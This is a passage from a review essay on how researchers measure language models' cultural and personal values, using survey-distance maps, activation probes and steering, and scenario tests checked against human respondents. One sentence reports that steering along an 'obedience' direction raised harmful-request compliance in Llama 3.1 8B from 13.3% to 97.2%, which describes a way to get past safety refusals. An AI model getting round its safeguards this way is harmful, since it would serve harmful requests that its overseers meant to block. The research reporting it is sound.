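Here P(a|q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and φ(a) is the number assigned to that answer. The weight w_q is +1 if agreeing expresses the value, −1 if it expresses the opposite, and 0 if the question is irrelevant. Suppose a question asks whether children must care for their parents and has a weight of +1 for tradition, with "agree" worth 1 and "disagree" worth 0. A model that agrees 70% of the time would gain 0.7 points for tradition from this question. Language models assigned the weights, so the map's axes depend partly on those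 models' ratings even though the respondents are real people.

Each model answered every question in 625 invented situations, which varied things such as economic pressure and social hierarchy. This gives a cloud of scores for each model, which the researchers compare with the cloud for each country's respondents. They use the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of both the centre and the spread. For a single value, and assuming bell-shaped distributions, it is:

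distance² = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

If a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. The distance is about 0.41, and nearly all of it comes from the difference between the averages.

The real results look similar. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. Differences between averages accounted for about 92% of the squared gap. Of the 12 models the researchers list as closed, nine were closest to a respondent type that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up only 10.5% of the WVS sample.

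Zhang and colleagues conclude that models cluster at the edge of human values or beyond it. This seems too strong for some of the newest models they tested. The centre of that unusual group of respondents, which includes about a tenth of the sample, lies 0.691 from the global human average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.643) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.608) are both closer to the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1.505, is a much clearer outlier.

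The comparison may also exaggerate how far the other models are from people. The human respondents answered the WVS without the invented situations. A general tendency to agree, like the one Meyer and colleagues found in personality tests, could also push a model towards the edge on any value for which most questions have a weight of +1.

The models also appear more uniform than people, with 11 of the 21 in the main table varying less than any national population. The method could explain part of this, because a model's score averages over the probabilities of all its possible answers, which removes some randomness, while each respondent gave only one answer per question. The spread also reflects changes of situation for a model but differences between individuals for a country.

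| Map | What determines a position | Human data | Comparison it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVaR | Features that help to identify the model and language behind an answer | None | Whether answers to open questions differ between models, languages or versions |
| *VALCON* | Answers to ten WVS questions | National survey results set the axes | Whether a model moves towards the stated values of particular countries |
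| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to 242 WVS questions, scored on ten values | About 95,000 respondents appear on the map | Whether a model's stated values fall within the human range |

Zhang and colleagues' map is better for comparing models with people, because it includes people as well as models and its dimensions have names. However, its prompts were mostly in English, so it can't show whether a model expresses different values to Korean and Arabic speakers. It also uses survey answers. UniVaR uses open-ended answers in 25 languages, which are closer to what users read, but the distances on its map have no established meaning.

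The missing evidence for UniVaR would not be hard to collect. Researchers could choose pairs of answers at various distances on the map and ask people in several countries how much the values in each pair differ. If the ratings rose with distance, even for answers of similar style and length, that would be a good reason to call UniVaR a map of values. To learn whether the values suit people, researchers would also have to ask which answer each person would rather receive.

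## Reading values from a model's internal activations

UniVaR, a learned map of the values in model answers, uses only the text a model produces, while an activation probe uses the numbers the model computes as it produces that text. Researchers hope that probes can measure values more directly than surveys do, with less influence from the order of the options or the model's tendency to agree.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, which researchers call a hidden state, or activations. Each list has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B. Many researchers think that models represent ideas such as tradition or security as directions, meaning particular combinations of numbers that rise and fall together, and that no single number has to represent an idea on its own.

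Outside researchers can read these states only if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The studies below therefore use open models, most of them small. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could repeat them on ChatGPT or Claude.

### From hidden states to a score

To build a probe, researchers run the model on some texts that express a value and some that don't, and record the hidden states. They then look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method subtracts one group's average state from the other's and divides by the length of the result:

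v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Two texts that stress children's duty to their parents have the states (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two texts without that emphasis have the states (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and the difference between them is (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

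Researchers score a new text by projecting its state onto the direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A text with the state (2, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, and one with the state (3, 2) scores 3.4. The two groups' averages score 6.4 and 1.4, so the cutoff halfway between them is 3.9. The probe would classify the first text as expressing the duty and the second as not expressing it.

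The same direction can also change what a model does, which researchers call steering. While the model is working, they add a multiple of the direction to its hidden state h:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 2, the state (3, 2) becomes (4.2, 3.6), and its score rises from 3.4 to 5.4. If the model's advice then puts more weight on family duty, the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, used such directions for seven concepts, including fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. For each pair of texts, such as a request for help making breakfast and one for help making a bomb, the probe had to score the two in the right order. With the largest BLOOMZ model they tested, which has about 7 billion parameters, the probe was right more than 81% of the time in ten of the 12 languages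 that were in the model's training data, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers had translated English datasets by machine and kept the original labels. The results show that a model can recognise an English dataset's concept of fairness in Swahili, but not what Swahili speakers consider fair. The researchers left cultural differences in values to later work.

### Chinese Social Values in six languages

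Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, start from one country's values instead. Their framework, Chinese Social Values, has 12 dimensions on three levels:

- national: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- societal: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- personal: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness

The researchers describe these values as rooted in Chinese culture. They are also the Core Socialist Values, which the Chinese Communist Party has promoted since 2012 in the same three groups. A high score therefore means that a model's values match an official list. It doesn't show how far Chinese people share that list's priorities.

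To build their dataset, C-Voices, the researchers took topics from *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. For each value they chose conflicting motives, partly using Schwartz's theory. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then wrote dilemmas with two actions, one that upholds the value and one that follows the conflicting motive. Two graduate students independently reviewed all 19,200 drafts and kept the 14,400 that both approved (κ = 0.80 on a sample). Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic brought the total to 86,400 items. The dataset cost about $5,800.

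For each value and layer, the researchers calculated a direction by subtracting the average state for actions that conflict with the value from the average for actions that align with it. They used 12,000 of the Chinese dilemmas to calculate the directions and kept 2,400 for testing. On the test dilemmas, projecting states onto these directions distinguished the two kinds of action 84% of the time, and between 75% and 92% of the time for individual values.

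They then asked four models to rate, from 0 to 4, how much each aligned action resembled what the model would choose. The table shows the averages, apparently converted to a scale of 0 to 100, with the change after steering in brackets.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
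| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Before steering, Mistral 7B rated the actions far lower in Chinese than in Russian. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would bring growth but damage wildlife habitats. The "freedom" option is to allow the resorts, on the grounds that local governments should choose their own path. Mistral 7B rated it 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

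The example is striking, but the low Chinese average may partly reflect poor fluency in Chinese, because Mistral's training data were mostly English and purely random ratings would average 50. The county dilemma also shows how much the results depend on the labels. The framework's definition of harmony includes harmony with nature, so refusing to build the resorts goes against one Chinese social value and arguably supports another.

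Steering raised the average rating in all 16 combinations of model and language. But Llama's score in Russian rose to 99.8 out of 100, so the model must have given nearly every action the top rating. That looks more like a tendency to agree with everything than a considered preference. The rating prompt shows only the aligned action, so the ratings can't be used to distinguish between the two.

Asking the model to choose between the two actions is a better test. For Qwen3-8B, the probability of choosing the aligned action was between 61.7% and 62.7% in all four languages, so the language of the question made little difference. The published table's caption calls these figures Likert scores, but they match the gains in choices given in the text. Steering added 5.6 points in Chinese, 7.3 in English, 9.3 in Japanese and 7.9 in Russian. These gains are moderate, and because the aligned action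 is option A, steering that made the model favour option A whatever its content would also raise the figures.

The directions came from Chinese dilemmas but raised ratings in all five other languages, so the models probably represent some of the same contrast in each language. Adding the directions at strengths above 1 sharply lowered scores, and steering every layer instead of the most responsive half lowered Qwen3-8B's ratings.

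### From definitions to stories

A probe trained on dilemmas may fail on other kinds of text. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained only on abstract discussion of a value can detect that value in a concrete story. The paper covered ten values, including patriotism, equality, individualism and curiosity, and six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. The training texts were short explanations of these sentences, in which GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the hidden states:

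predicted relevance = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the hidden state, w holds the weights that define the direction, and b is a constant. This method adjusts the direction step by step to reduce prediction error, which a difference of averages does not do.

The probes generalized well to stories and to written reasoning about decisions. In one story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The word "curiosity" never appears, but a good curiosity probe should still respond. In all six models, the probe for each value scored stories about that value higher than stories about the others, and the same was true of the written reasoning. The probes must therefore detect more than the names of the values.

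The probes may still detect only what a text is about. The unrelated training sentences described things like a breeze in a park, so a probe could succeed by learning the topic of patriotism without learning whether a text favours it. A speech attacking patriotism might then score as high as one praising it. C-Voices largely avoids this problem because both actions belong to the same dilemma.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' directions. This changed which action the models chose in concrete situations and whether they judged a story relevant to a value, but not how they judged abstract texts. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the model. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the abstract texts were so clearly relevant or irrelevant that steering was unlikely to change the answer. They had removed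 such cases from the concrete tests.

### Information a model has but does not use

Steering is stronger evidence than classification because a probe can read information that has no effect on the model's answer. In the two-number example, the first number alone separates the two groups, since it is 3 or more for texts that express the duty and 2 or less for the others. If the model's advice depended only on the second number, a probe that read the first would still classify all four texts correctly, but changing the first number would not change the advice.

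In the Chinese study, the values that were easiest to classify were not always the easiest to steer towards. Freedom was among the easiest to classify, but steering towards it left Qwen3-8B's choices in Chinese almost unchanged (−0.2 points). The rule of law was among the hardest, yet steering towards it added 15.6 points.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison on Schwartz's ten values and found that the best direction for telling texts apart was not the best one for changing a model's answers. Standard classifiers trained on hidden states reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.95 out of 1. But steering Qwen2.5-7B with the classifiers' directions raised its scores on a six-point questionnaire by only 1.72 points, while steering with a simple difference of averages raised them by 2.41.

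In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied information that models have but fail to use. They built 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on national customs. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. According to the Atlas, people there don't open gifts immediately. The researchers sometimes added a false statement that people there do open gifts immediately.

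When the prompt named only the country, between 58% and 75% of the advice from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B matched the documented custom. Adding a false statement reduced this to between 16% and 43%.

A probe could often predict whether a model would resist the false statement before the model began its response. Given one case of resistance and one of compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 79% of the time for Llama, 84% for Gemma and 92% for Qwen. A comparison probe that used only the words in the prompt ranked them correctly 65% to 68% of the time.

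To find out what caused the wrong answers, the researchers replaced the hidden states for the false statement with an average state from the rest of the scenario. They did this in early layers, before those where the statement has most of its effect.

| Share of advice matching the custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right from the country alone: false statement left in | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
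| Model right from the country alone: false statement erased | 84.7% | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| Model wrong from the country alone: false statement left in | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| Model wrong from the country alone: false statement erased | 27.3% | 30.5% | 22.9% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that the models keep their knowledge of the country but the false statement overrides it. This is probably right, but erasing the statement is much like deleting it from the prompt, so it's unsurprising that the old answer comes back. The more informative result is that blocking the statement in just four of Llama's 32 layers had 73% of the effect of blocking it in all of them.

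A probe could therefore find the right custom inside a model that then gives the wrong advice. Small changes in the prompt's wording also greatly affect the advice. When the prompt attributed the false statement to a guide to local customs, at most 7.5% of the advice from any of the three models matched the real custom. When the user expressed doubt about the statement, between 43% and 91% matched.

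The study also includes a numerical comparison with people, which UniVaR's map lacks. For 43 countries, Arif and colleagues correlated the distances between countries in the models' hidden states with distances based on WVS answers. The correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Accounting for geography reduced them to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44. So the models place countries with similar values somewhat closer together. Naming the United States changed the hidden states less than naming any other country, which suggests that all three models' default setting is close to an American one.

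### A value or general approval

Successful steering shows that a direction affects a model's output, but not that researchers have labelled it correctly. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give good reason to doubt such labels in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", then found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. In the layer they chose, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and predicted the model's choices well (r = 0.89).

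The direction affected much more than values. Steering along it changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, and pushed the model towards "correct" over "incorrect", but had no effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana". Scores along the direction also correlated almost perfectly with scores along a direction for simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b" (r = 0.995). The same general pattern appeared in eight models.

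The figure of 0.995 is less remarkable than it looks, because any two directions that cleanly separate true statements from false ones will give highly correlated scores. The steering results are more convincing. They suggest that the models have something like a general axis of approval, running from "no, bad, false" to "yes, good, true".

This is a serious problem for the Chinese study. The conflicting motives in C-Voices include racial superiority, revenge, nepotism and "blindly worshipping foreign things". In many of the dilemmas, most people anywhere would approve of one action and disapprove of the other. The 12 directions could therefore mostly represent general approval and include little that is specifically Chinese. Researchers could check this by steering towards friendliness and seeing whether support for patriotism rises as much as it does when they steer towards patriotism itself.

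A steered model can also generate reasons for the answer it is steered towards. When Lu and colleagues steered a model towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it gave the reason that "i" comes before "h". A steered model's explanation of its choice is therefore poor evidence that it has adopted a value.

But general approval can't explain everything. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards power and towards benevolence, then had it play text-based games in which it could behave unethically. The stronger of two power directions increased power-seeking by 11.3% and ethical violations by 12.3%, while both benevolence directions reduced power-seeking and violations. A single axis of approval is unlikely to explain why steering towards these two values had opposite effects. The ten directions also roughly formed the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with similar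 values close together.

### Values by default and values on request

Han and colleagues mainly asked whether a model expresses a value in the same way with and without a prompt telling it to. This matters because many researchers find their directions by telling a model to prioritise, say, tradition, while most users give no such instruction.

They collected 26,334 real questions that people had put to chatbots and had models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini labelled which answers expressed the value. This gave two directions for each value, a default one and a prompted one. To see what was unique to the default direction, the researchers subtracted the part that it shared with the prompted one:

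default only = d − [(d · p) / (p · p)] p

If the default direction d is (3, 1) and the prompted direction p is (4, 0), the fraction is 12/16, or 0.75. The shared part is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1).

| Steering direction (Qwen2.5-7B, five languages) | Change on questionnaire (six-point scale) | Change in free answers (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
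| Default, shared part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, shared part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted and default directions overlap, but each has a part that the other lacks. Without the shared part, the prompted direction is much more powerful on the questionnaire than in free answers, where the two directions do about equally well.

Part of the difference between the prompted and default directions appears to reflect obedience. The differences were similar in direction for all ten values. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B along their average, attempts to make it comply with harmful requests succeeded 97.2% of the time on one test, up from 13.3%. A "tradition" probe built from prompted answers could therefore partly measure how closely a model is following instructions. It might give a high reading when a prompt asks for traditional advice but do little to predict what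 the model tells a user who simply asks about a care home.

To help address the doubt about general approval, researchers could use the same subtraction to remove the approval axis from each of the 12 Chinese directions, then test whether what remains still changes the models' choices.

### Where people came in

Zhang, Kang and colleagues report no human raters. In the other four studies in the table, people had a small role, mostly checking language models' output.

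| Study | Source of the labels or scores | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an aligned and a conflicting action for each dilemma | Two graduate students approved the Chinese items, and five others proofread the translations |
| Zhang, Kang and colleagues | GPT-4o scored each word | No human check of the probes, and three other language models rated the stories |
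| Arif and colleagues | The Cultural Atlas supplied the customs, and two LLM judges labelled the advice | Three annotators rated 200 scenarios and labelled 65 pieces of advice |
| Lu and colleagues | The tested model's own hidden states and answers | Experts checked ratings of the model's reasoning on 120 items |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers | Three annotators checked 300 items and agreed with 91.5% of the labels |

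The Chinese study came closest to consulting members of a culture, because its two reviewers judged whether each dilemma was consistent with Chinese norms. But two graduate students can't represent a country, and they approved dilemmas without saying which action they would take. Neither Arif and colleagues nor Han and colleagues give their annotators' cultures. None of the five studies asked people from several cultures whether a model with a high reading gave advice that suited them. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models along WVS dimensions, did compare its scenarios with people's answers.

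C-Voices would be a good place to start, because people can answer its dilemmas as easily as models can. If most Chinese respondents chose to protect the habitats in the mountain county, steering a model towards the "freedom" option would raise its score for Chinese Social Values but move it away from Chinese opinion.

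## Scenario tests checked against human respondents

A scenario test replaces a question such as "how important is family in your life?" with a choice in a concrete situation, such as whether to move a mother into a care home. Researchers often use a language model to decide which value each option expresses. In DailyDilemmas, one of the tests that Didenko and colleagues review, GPT-4 wrote 1,360 dilemmas and also extracted the values at stake in them. When GPT-4 Turbo answered 100 of these dilemmas five times, its choices hardly varied. The test is therefore repeatable for that model, but this result doesn't establish whether GPT-4 labelled the values correctly.

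Researchers can instead survey people once to learn which values each choice reflects. They ask the same respondents about their values and about what they would do in each scenario. If the people who feel most strongly about family duty are also the most likely to keep the mother at home, that choice is evidence of valuing family duty. The researchers can then score any number of models on the same scenarios without surveying anyone again.

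### From ten survey questions to 600 dilemmas

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (June 2026) builds such a test from the ten WVS questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. It extends Dang and Masud's *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, which appeared a month earlier. Both versions describe 600 scenarios, including 300 for testing, and use the same three small models, so they amount to one study. The later version has a third author, Tung Kieu, and adds the checks with people.

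The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write scenarios about family, work and the law, each with two options at opposite ends of a survey question, and then selected 60 for each question by hand. For the question about how important God is, for instance, one scenario describes a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, which the model can support or oppose. The link between the question and this scenario is plausible but loose, since a devout employee from a religious minority might support the plan because the company's calendar leaves out her festivals.

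To score a model, the researchers label the two options A and B in random order and convert the logits of the two letters into probabilities, as some survey studies do. If the secular or self-expressive option has a logit of 2 and the other option has a logit of 1, the secular or self-expressive option gets a probability of 0.73. They average these probabilities over scenarios and rescale the average to the survey question's scale. On the ten-point question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, an average of 0.73 becomes 1 + 9 × 0.73, or about 7.6.

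The main benefit of scenario tests is that models can't avoid choosing. When asked the survey questions directly, Llama 3.2 3B refused 10% of them with a short country prompt and 30% with a detailed one. About 40% of Qwen3 4B's direct answers were 5 or 6 out of 10, regardless of the prompt.

In the scenarios, all three models looked more secular and more self-expressive than in their direct answers. The researchers conclude that direct questions hide the models' underlying preferences, but the change of scale may also explain the difference. A person who rates homosexuality 7 out of 10 might choose the accepting option every time, and a model that always chose that option would score 10. The scenario score measures how likely a model is to choose an option, not how strongly it holds an opinion, so the distance between that score and a country's survey average is hard to interpret.

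### What 65 Vietnamese respondents chose

Claude Opus 4.7 and two people, one from India and one from Vietnam, first checked whether each of the 300 test scenarios was on topic, neutral and realistic. At least two of the three accepted 296 of the scenarios. They disagreed mostly about neutrality. Claude marked 25 scenarios as not neutral, one person marked 15 and the other marked none.

The more informative check was an online survey of 65 Vietnamese people. Each answered the ten WVS questions directly and made choices in 30 scenarios, three for each question. The researchers used two tests to check whether the direct answers predicted the choices. The first correlates a person's answer with the number of matching choices, from 0 to 3. The second is a logistic regression, which predicts each choice separately and allows for some options being more popular than others. The p-values below are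 corrected for testing ten questions.

| Survey question | Axis of the map | Rank correlation | p, correlation | p, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | Traditional–secular | 0.65 | <0.001 | 0.836 |
| Respect for authority | Traditional–secular | 0.58 | <0.001 | 0.897 |
| Autonomy of children | Traditional–secular | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.633 |
| National pride | Traditional–secular | 0.12 | 0.436 | 0.633 |
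| Abortion | Traditional–secular | 0.07 | 0.580 | 0.001 |
| Homosexuality | Survival–self-expression | 0.57 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Happiness | Survival–self-expression | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.632 |
| Signing petitions | Survival–self-expression | 0.13 | 0.436 | 0.534 |
| Security or self-expression as a national goal | Survival–self-expression | −0.11 | 0.436 | 0.838 |
| Trust in other people | Survival–self-expression | −0.30 | 0.034 | 0.534 |

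The paper reports that six of the ten questions reached significance in at least one test. One of the six is trust, but its correlation is negative: people who expressed more trust in others chose the trusting options less often. This is evidence against the trust scenarios, so five is a fairer total. Only the homosexuality question passed both tests.

Four of these five questions belong to the traditional–secular axis. The question about homosexuality is the only one on the survival–self-expression axis whose answers predicted choices in the intended direction. The researchers later steered Qwen to within 0.21 units of Vietnam's position on the map, but that distance is measured on both axes, and this survey gives little support to the survival–self-expression axis.

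The researchers explain the failures by pointing out that the happiness scenarios set happiness against duty, the national pride scenarios contrast nationalism with cosmopolitanism, and the question about national goals became a set of choices about a person's own life. They infer that the scenarios are valid where a survey question translates directly into a choice, and that the other scenarios capture the broader axis. The first inference is reasonable, but the second goes beyond the published tests, which compare choices with single questions. The researchers could test the second by correlating each respondent's choices with that person's overall position on the axis.

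The sample is also small. With 65 people, a measured correlation of 0.13 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so some of the other questions may correlate modestly with choices.

The disagreement between the correlation and the regression is more troubling. Both use the same answers, yet the importance of God has the strongest correlation of all and no detectable effect in the regression. A coding error could cause this, and there is a sign of one elsewhere in the paper. The country profiles the researchers gave the models describe a typical Mexican as "Not at all happy" and a typical Dane as "Not very happy", which looks like a happiness scale read backwards.

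### A scoring key built from people's ratings

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used respondents' answers to determine what each item meant, whereas the researchers in the Vietnamese study decided what each option meant in advance and then checked it. The items were based on 104 real questions from chatbot logs, the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question, making 520 items.

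The researchers then recruited 681 people, about 46 for each reply. Participants rated how similar a reply was to their own thoughts on a six-point scale, then completed the 21-question Portrait Values Questionnaire. For each reply, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between its ratings and the raters' scores on each of Schwartz's ten values.

One of the real items comes from a student whose best friend is using drugs, and the reply advises asking a trusted adult to step in. Suppose five people rate it, and their ranks on conformity are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If their ratings of the reply rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the differences d between the ranks are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the correlation is:

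ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

People who value conformity tend to agree with the reply (the real correlation was 0.53), so a model that agrees with it earns points for conformity. A reply counts towards a value if its correlation with that value is at least 0.3 and statistically significant. The table shows a small key made from four of the published items, with invented model ratings.

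| Question and reply | Counts towards | Model's rating (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| My friend uses drugs: ask a trusted adult to step in | Conformity (0.53) | 5 |
| I feel lonely: contact family, old friends or colleagues | Achievement (0.49), power (0.37) | 6 |
| I spend on impulse when bored: try free adventures such as urban exploration | Hedonism (0.35) | 3 |
| I cook vegetarian food but my wife wants meat: she should respect that or cook more | Power (0.35), benevolence (0.32) | 4 |

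A model's score for a value is its average rating of the replies that count towards that value, minus its average rating of all replies. The subtraction removes the effect of a general tendency to agree. The average for all replies is 4.5 here, so power scores (6 + 4) / 2 − 4.5, or +0.5. Achievement scores +1.5, conformity +0.5, benevolence −0.5 and hedonism −1.5.

With the full key, most of the 44 models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on tradition, power and achievement. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, but the researchers have released the items, so anyone can score current models.

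Some entries in the key are surprising. Most readers would probably call the advice to contact family and old friends benevolent or traditional, but raters who agreed with it more tended to score lower on benevolence (−0.34) and tradition (−0.40). Such correlations may reveal unexpected links, or they may be accidental. The researchers calculated 5,200 correlations between replies and values, each based on 46 raters. By chance alone, about 4% of these, or roughly 220, would be beyond 0.3 in either direction. The researchers found 549, so up to 40% of the entries could be accidental. Repeating the test with a second group of raters would show which ones replicate.

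Han, Choi and colleagues also used their method to check labels from two older datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA. Of 20 texts drawn from each, the original label matched people's measured values for only one from ValueNet and two from FULCRA. They attribute these mismatches largely to annotators' biases and stereotypes. When they asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed a given value, only 9 of 80 correlated with that value.

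Another possible reason is that a correlation requires respondents to disagree. If nearly everyone would help a sick neighbour, a reply recommending it expresses benevolence but does not distinguish benevolent people from others. The key therefore leaves out values that almost everyone shares, even though a model that violated them would offend the most people.

### Would the key work in another country?

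The raters were English speakers recruited online, with limited ethnic diversity. The researchers argue that this matters less than in most studies because psychologists have validated the Schwartz questionnaire across many countries. That validation supports comparing people's value scores across countries, but it doesn't show that agreement with a particular reply means the same thing everywhere. In a place where almost everyone would involve an adult in a friend's drug problem, agreeing to do so would be weak evidence about a person's conformity.

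A direct test would repeat the ratings in a second country, but it would need more raters per reply. With 46 raters in each country, a correlation of 0.35 in one and zero in the other would not be a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.3 and zero would require about 170 raters in each country. The Vietnamese study has the same gap, because the researchers used its scenarios to compare models with Denmark, India and Mexico without surveying anyone there.

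### Asking people for their reasons

Re³Culture (October 2026), a dataset by Yao and colleagues, covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It contains more than 1,400 value questionnaires, 20,000 statements of principle and 6,000 answered questions. Participants named the values behind their answers, so nobody had to infer those values from a choice.

The researchers gathered candidate questions from chatbot logs and existing datasets. GPT-5.2 removed questions that seemed unrealistic or that facts alone could settle. Further filters kept questions on which models role-playing people from different cultures gave answers based on different values.

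Each participant completed the Schwartz and Hofstede questionnaires once. In every round of the main task, the participant chose a topic, such as obligations to parents, and wrote three to five principles about how people should behave, in order of importance. One example principle in the instructions is that Singaporean society expects people to look after their parents as a family duty. The participant then picked a question, ranked the values that mattered for it, wrote a reply and listed responses to avoid. Participants did all this twice, once for what they thought their community expected and once for what they themselves believed.

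Participants could answer a question only if they scored it at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism. They were instructed not to copy the examples or repeat a principle in other words. Local recruitment firms handled quality assurance.

The researchers also had a language model, rather than the participants, judge whether each reply fitted the participant's ranked values. It judged 95.3% of replies consistent, and 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. The order therefore made some difference, but the model judged most replies consistent with either order.

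One problem for scoring keys is that participants' priorities changed with the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A test made mostly of legal scenarios could therefore measure a model's values differently from one about personal choices.

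People can also give the same answer because of different values. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first was concerned with accuracy and the second with harm to society and public order. A scoring key would treat their answers as identical. Keys can still be useful because they only have to hold as a tendency across many people, but a single answer is limited evidence of one person's values.

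These findings help explain why the Vietnamese survey worked for some questions. Respondents' views on homosexuality predicted their choices in scenarios about homosexuality, but in Re³Culture, general Schwartz values barely predicted people's priorities in concrete situations. Keys probably work best for specific attitudes and worst for broad values such as tradition.

Re³Culture's filters and participants both favoured questions that seemed culturally distinctive, so the dataset can't show how much the four cultures differ on ordinary requests for advice. In nearly all the cultures tested, models that simulated community members came closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what the participants believed themselves. A developer who used only participants' answers about their community as the human reference would probably get a more flattering result.

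Generative Psychometrics for Values works with reasons instead of fixed choices. A language model extracts value-laden statements from free text, such as a chatbot's advice, and scores them for the values they express. The method could distinguish the two answers about misinformation, because both participants explained their reasoning, and it needs no new scenarios when the topic changes. But the scores depend on how a model interprets the text, not on the measured values of people who agree with it. The poor results for the labels in ValueNet and FULCRA are a reason to be cautious about such interpretations. The method seems better suited to describing which values a text appears to express than to predicting who would agree with it.

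### Comparing choices without inferring values

In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) compare models' choices directly with people's, without inferring values from those choices. They turned Indonesian news stories from 2024 into 1,834 dilemmas with four options each, and sorted them by the five principles of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology. They recruited 185 Indonesians and had five of them answer each dilemma. A model's score on a dilemma is the share of those five who chose the same option as the model.

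GPT-5.4 averaged 0.515 with the better of two prompts. The researchers describe scores of around 0.5 as substantial misalignment with Indonesian preferences, but the Indonesian participants also disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was between 0.17 and 0.19 for all five principles. The published scores imply that a model that always picked the most popular option would reach only about 0.62, and that two participants chose the same option less than half the time. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with the average participant more often than the participants agreed with each other.

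The researchers also report that models did worst on religion and unity. Unity was the principle people agreed on least, so lower scores there are partly unavoidable. This design doesn't require any assumption about what a choice reveals, but it provides little evidence of how a model would handle a dilemma outside the set.

### Using a human key on a model

Asking people only once saves a lot of money. Han, Choi and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task expected to take 20 minutes, so their 681 participants, who supplied about 24,000 ratings, cost roughly £2,000. Having 46 people rate each of the 44 models' own replies to the 104 questions would have required about 210,000 ratings, and more for every new model. Covering more cultures also raises the cost. Yao and colleagues paid about $15 per participant-hour in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including the recruitment firms' services.

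Part of the saving comes from measuring something narrower. The *Value Portrait* key scores a model's stated agreement with replies that GPT-4o wrote. The model's own reply to a lonely user asking for help might be quite different.

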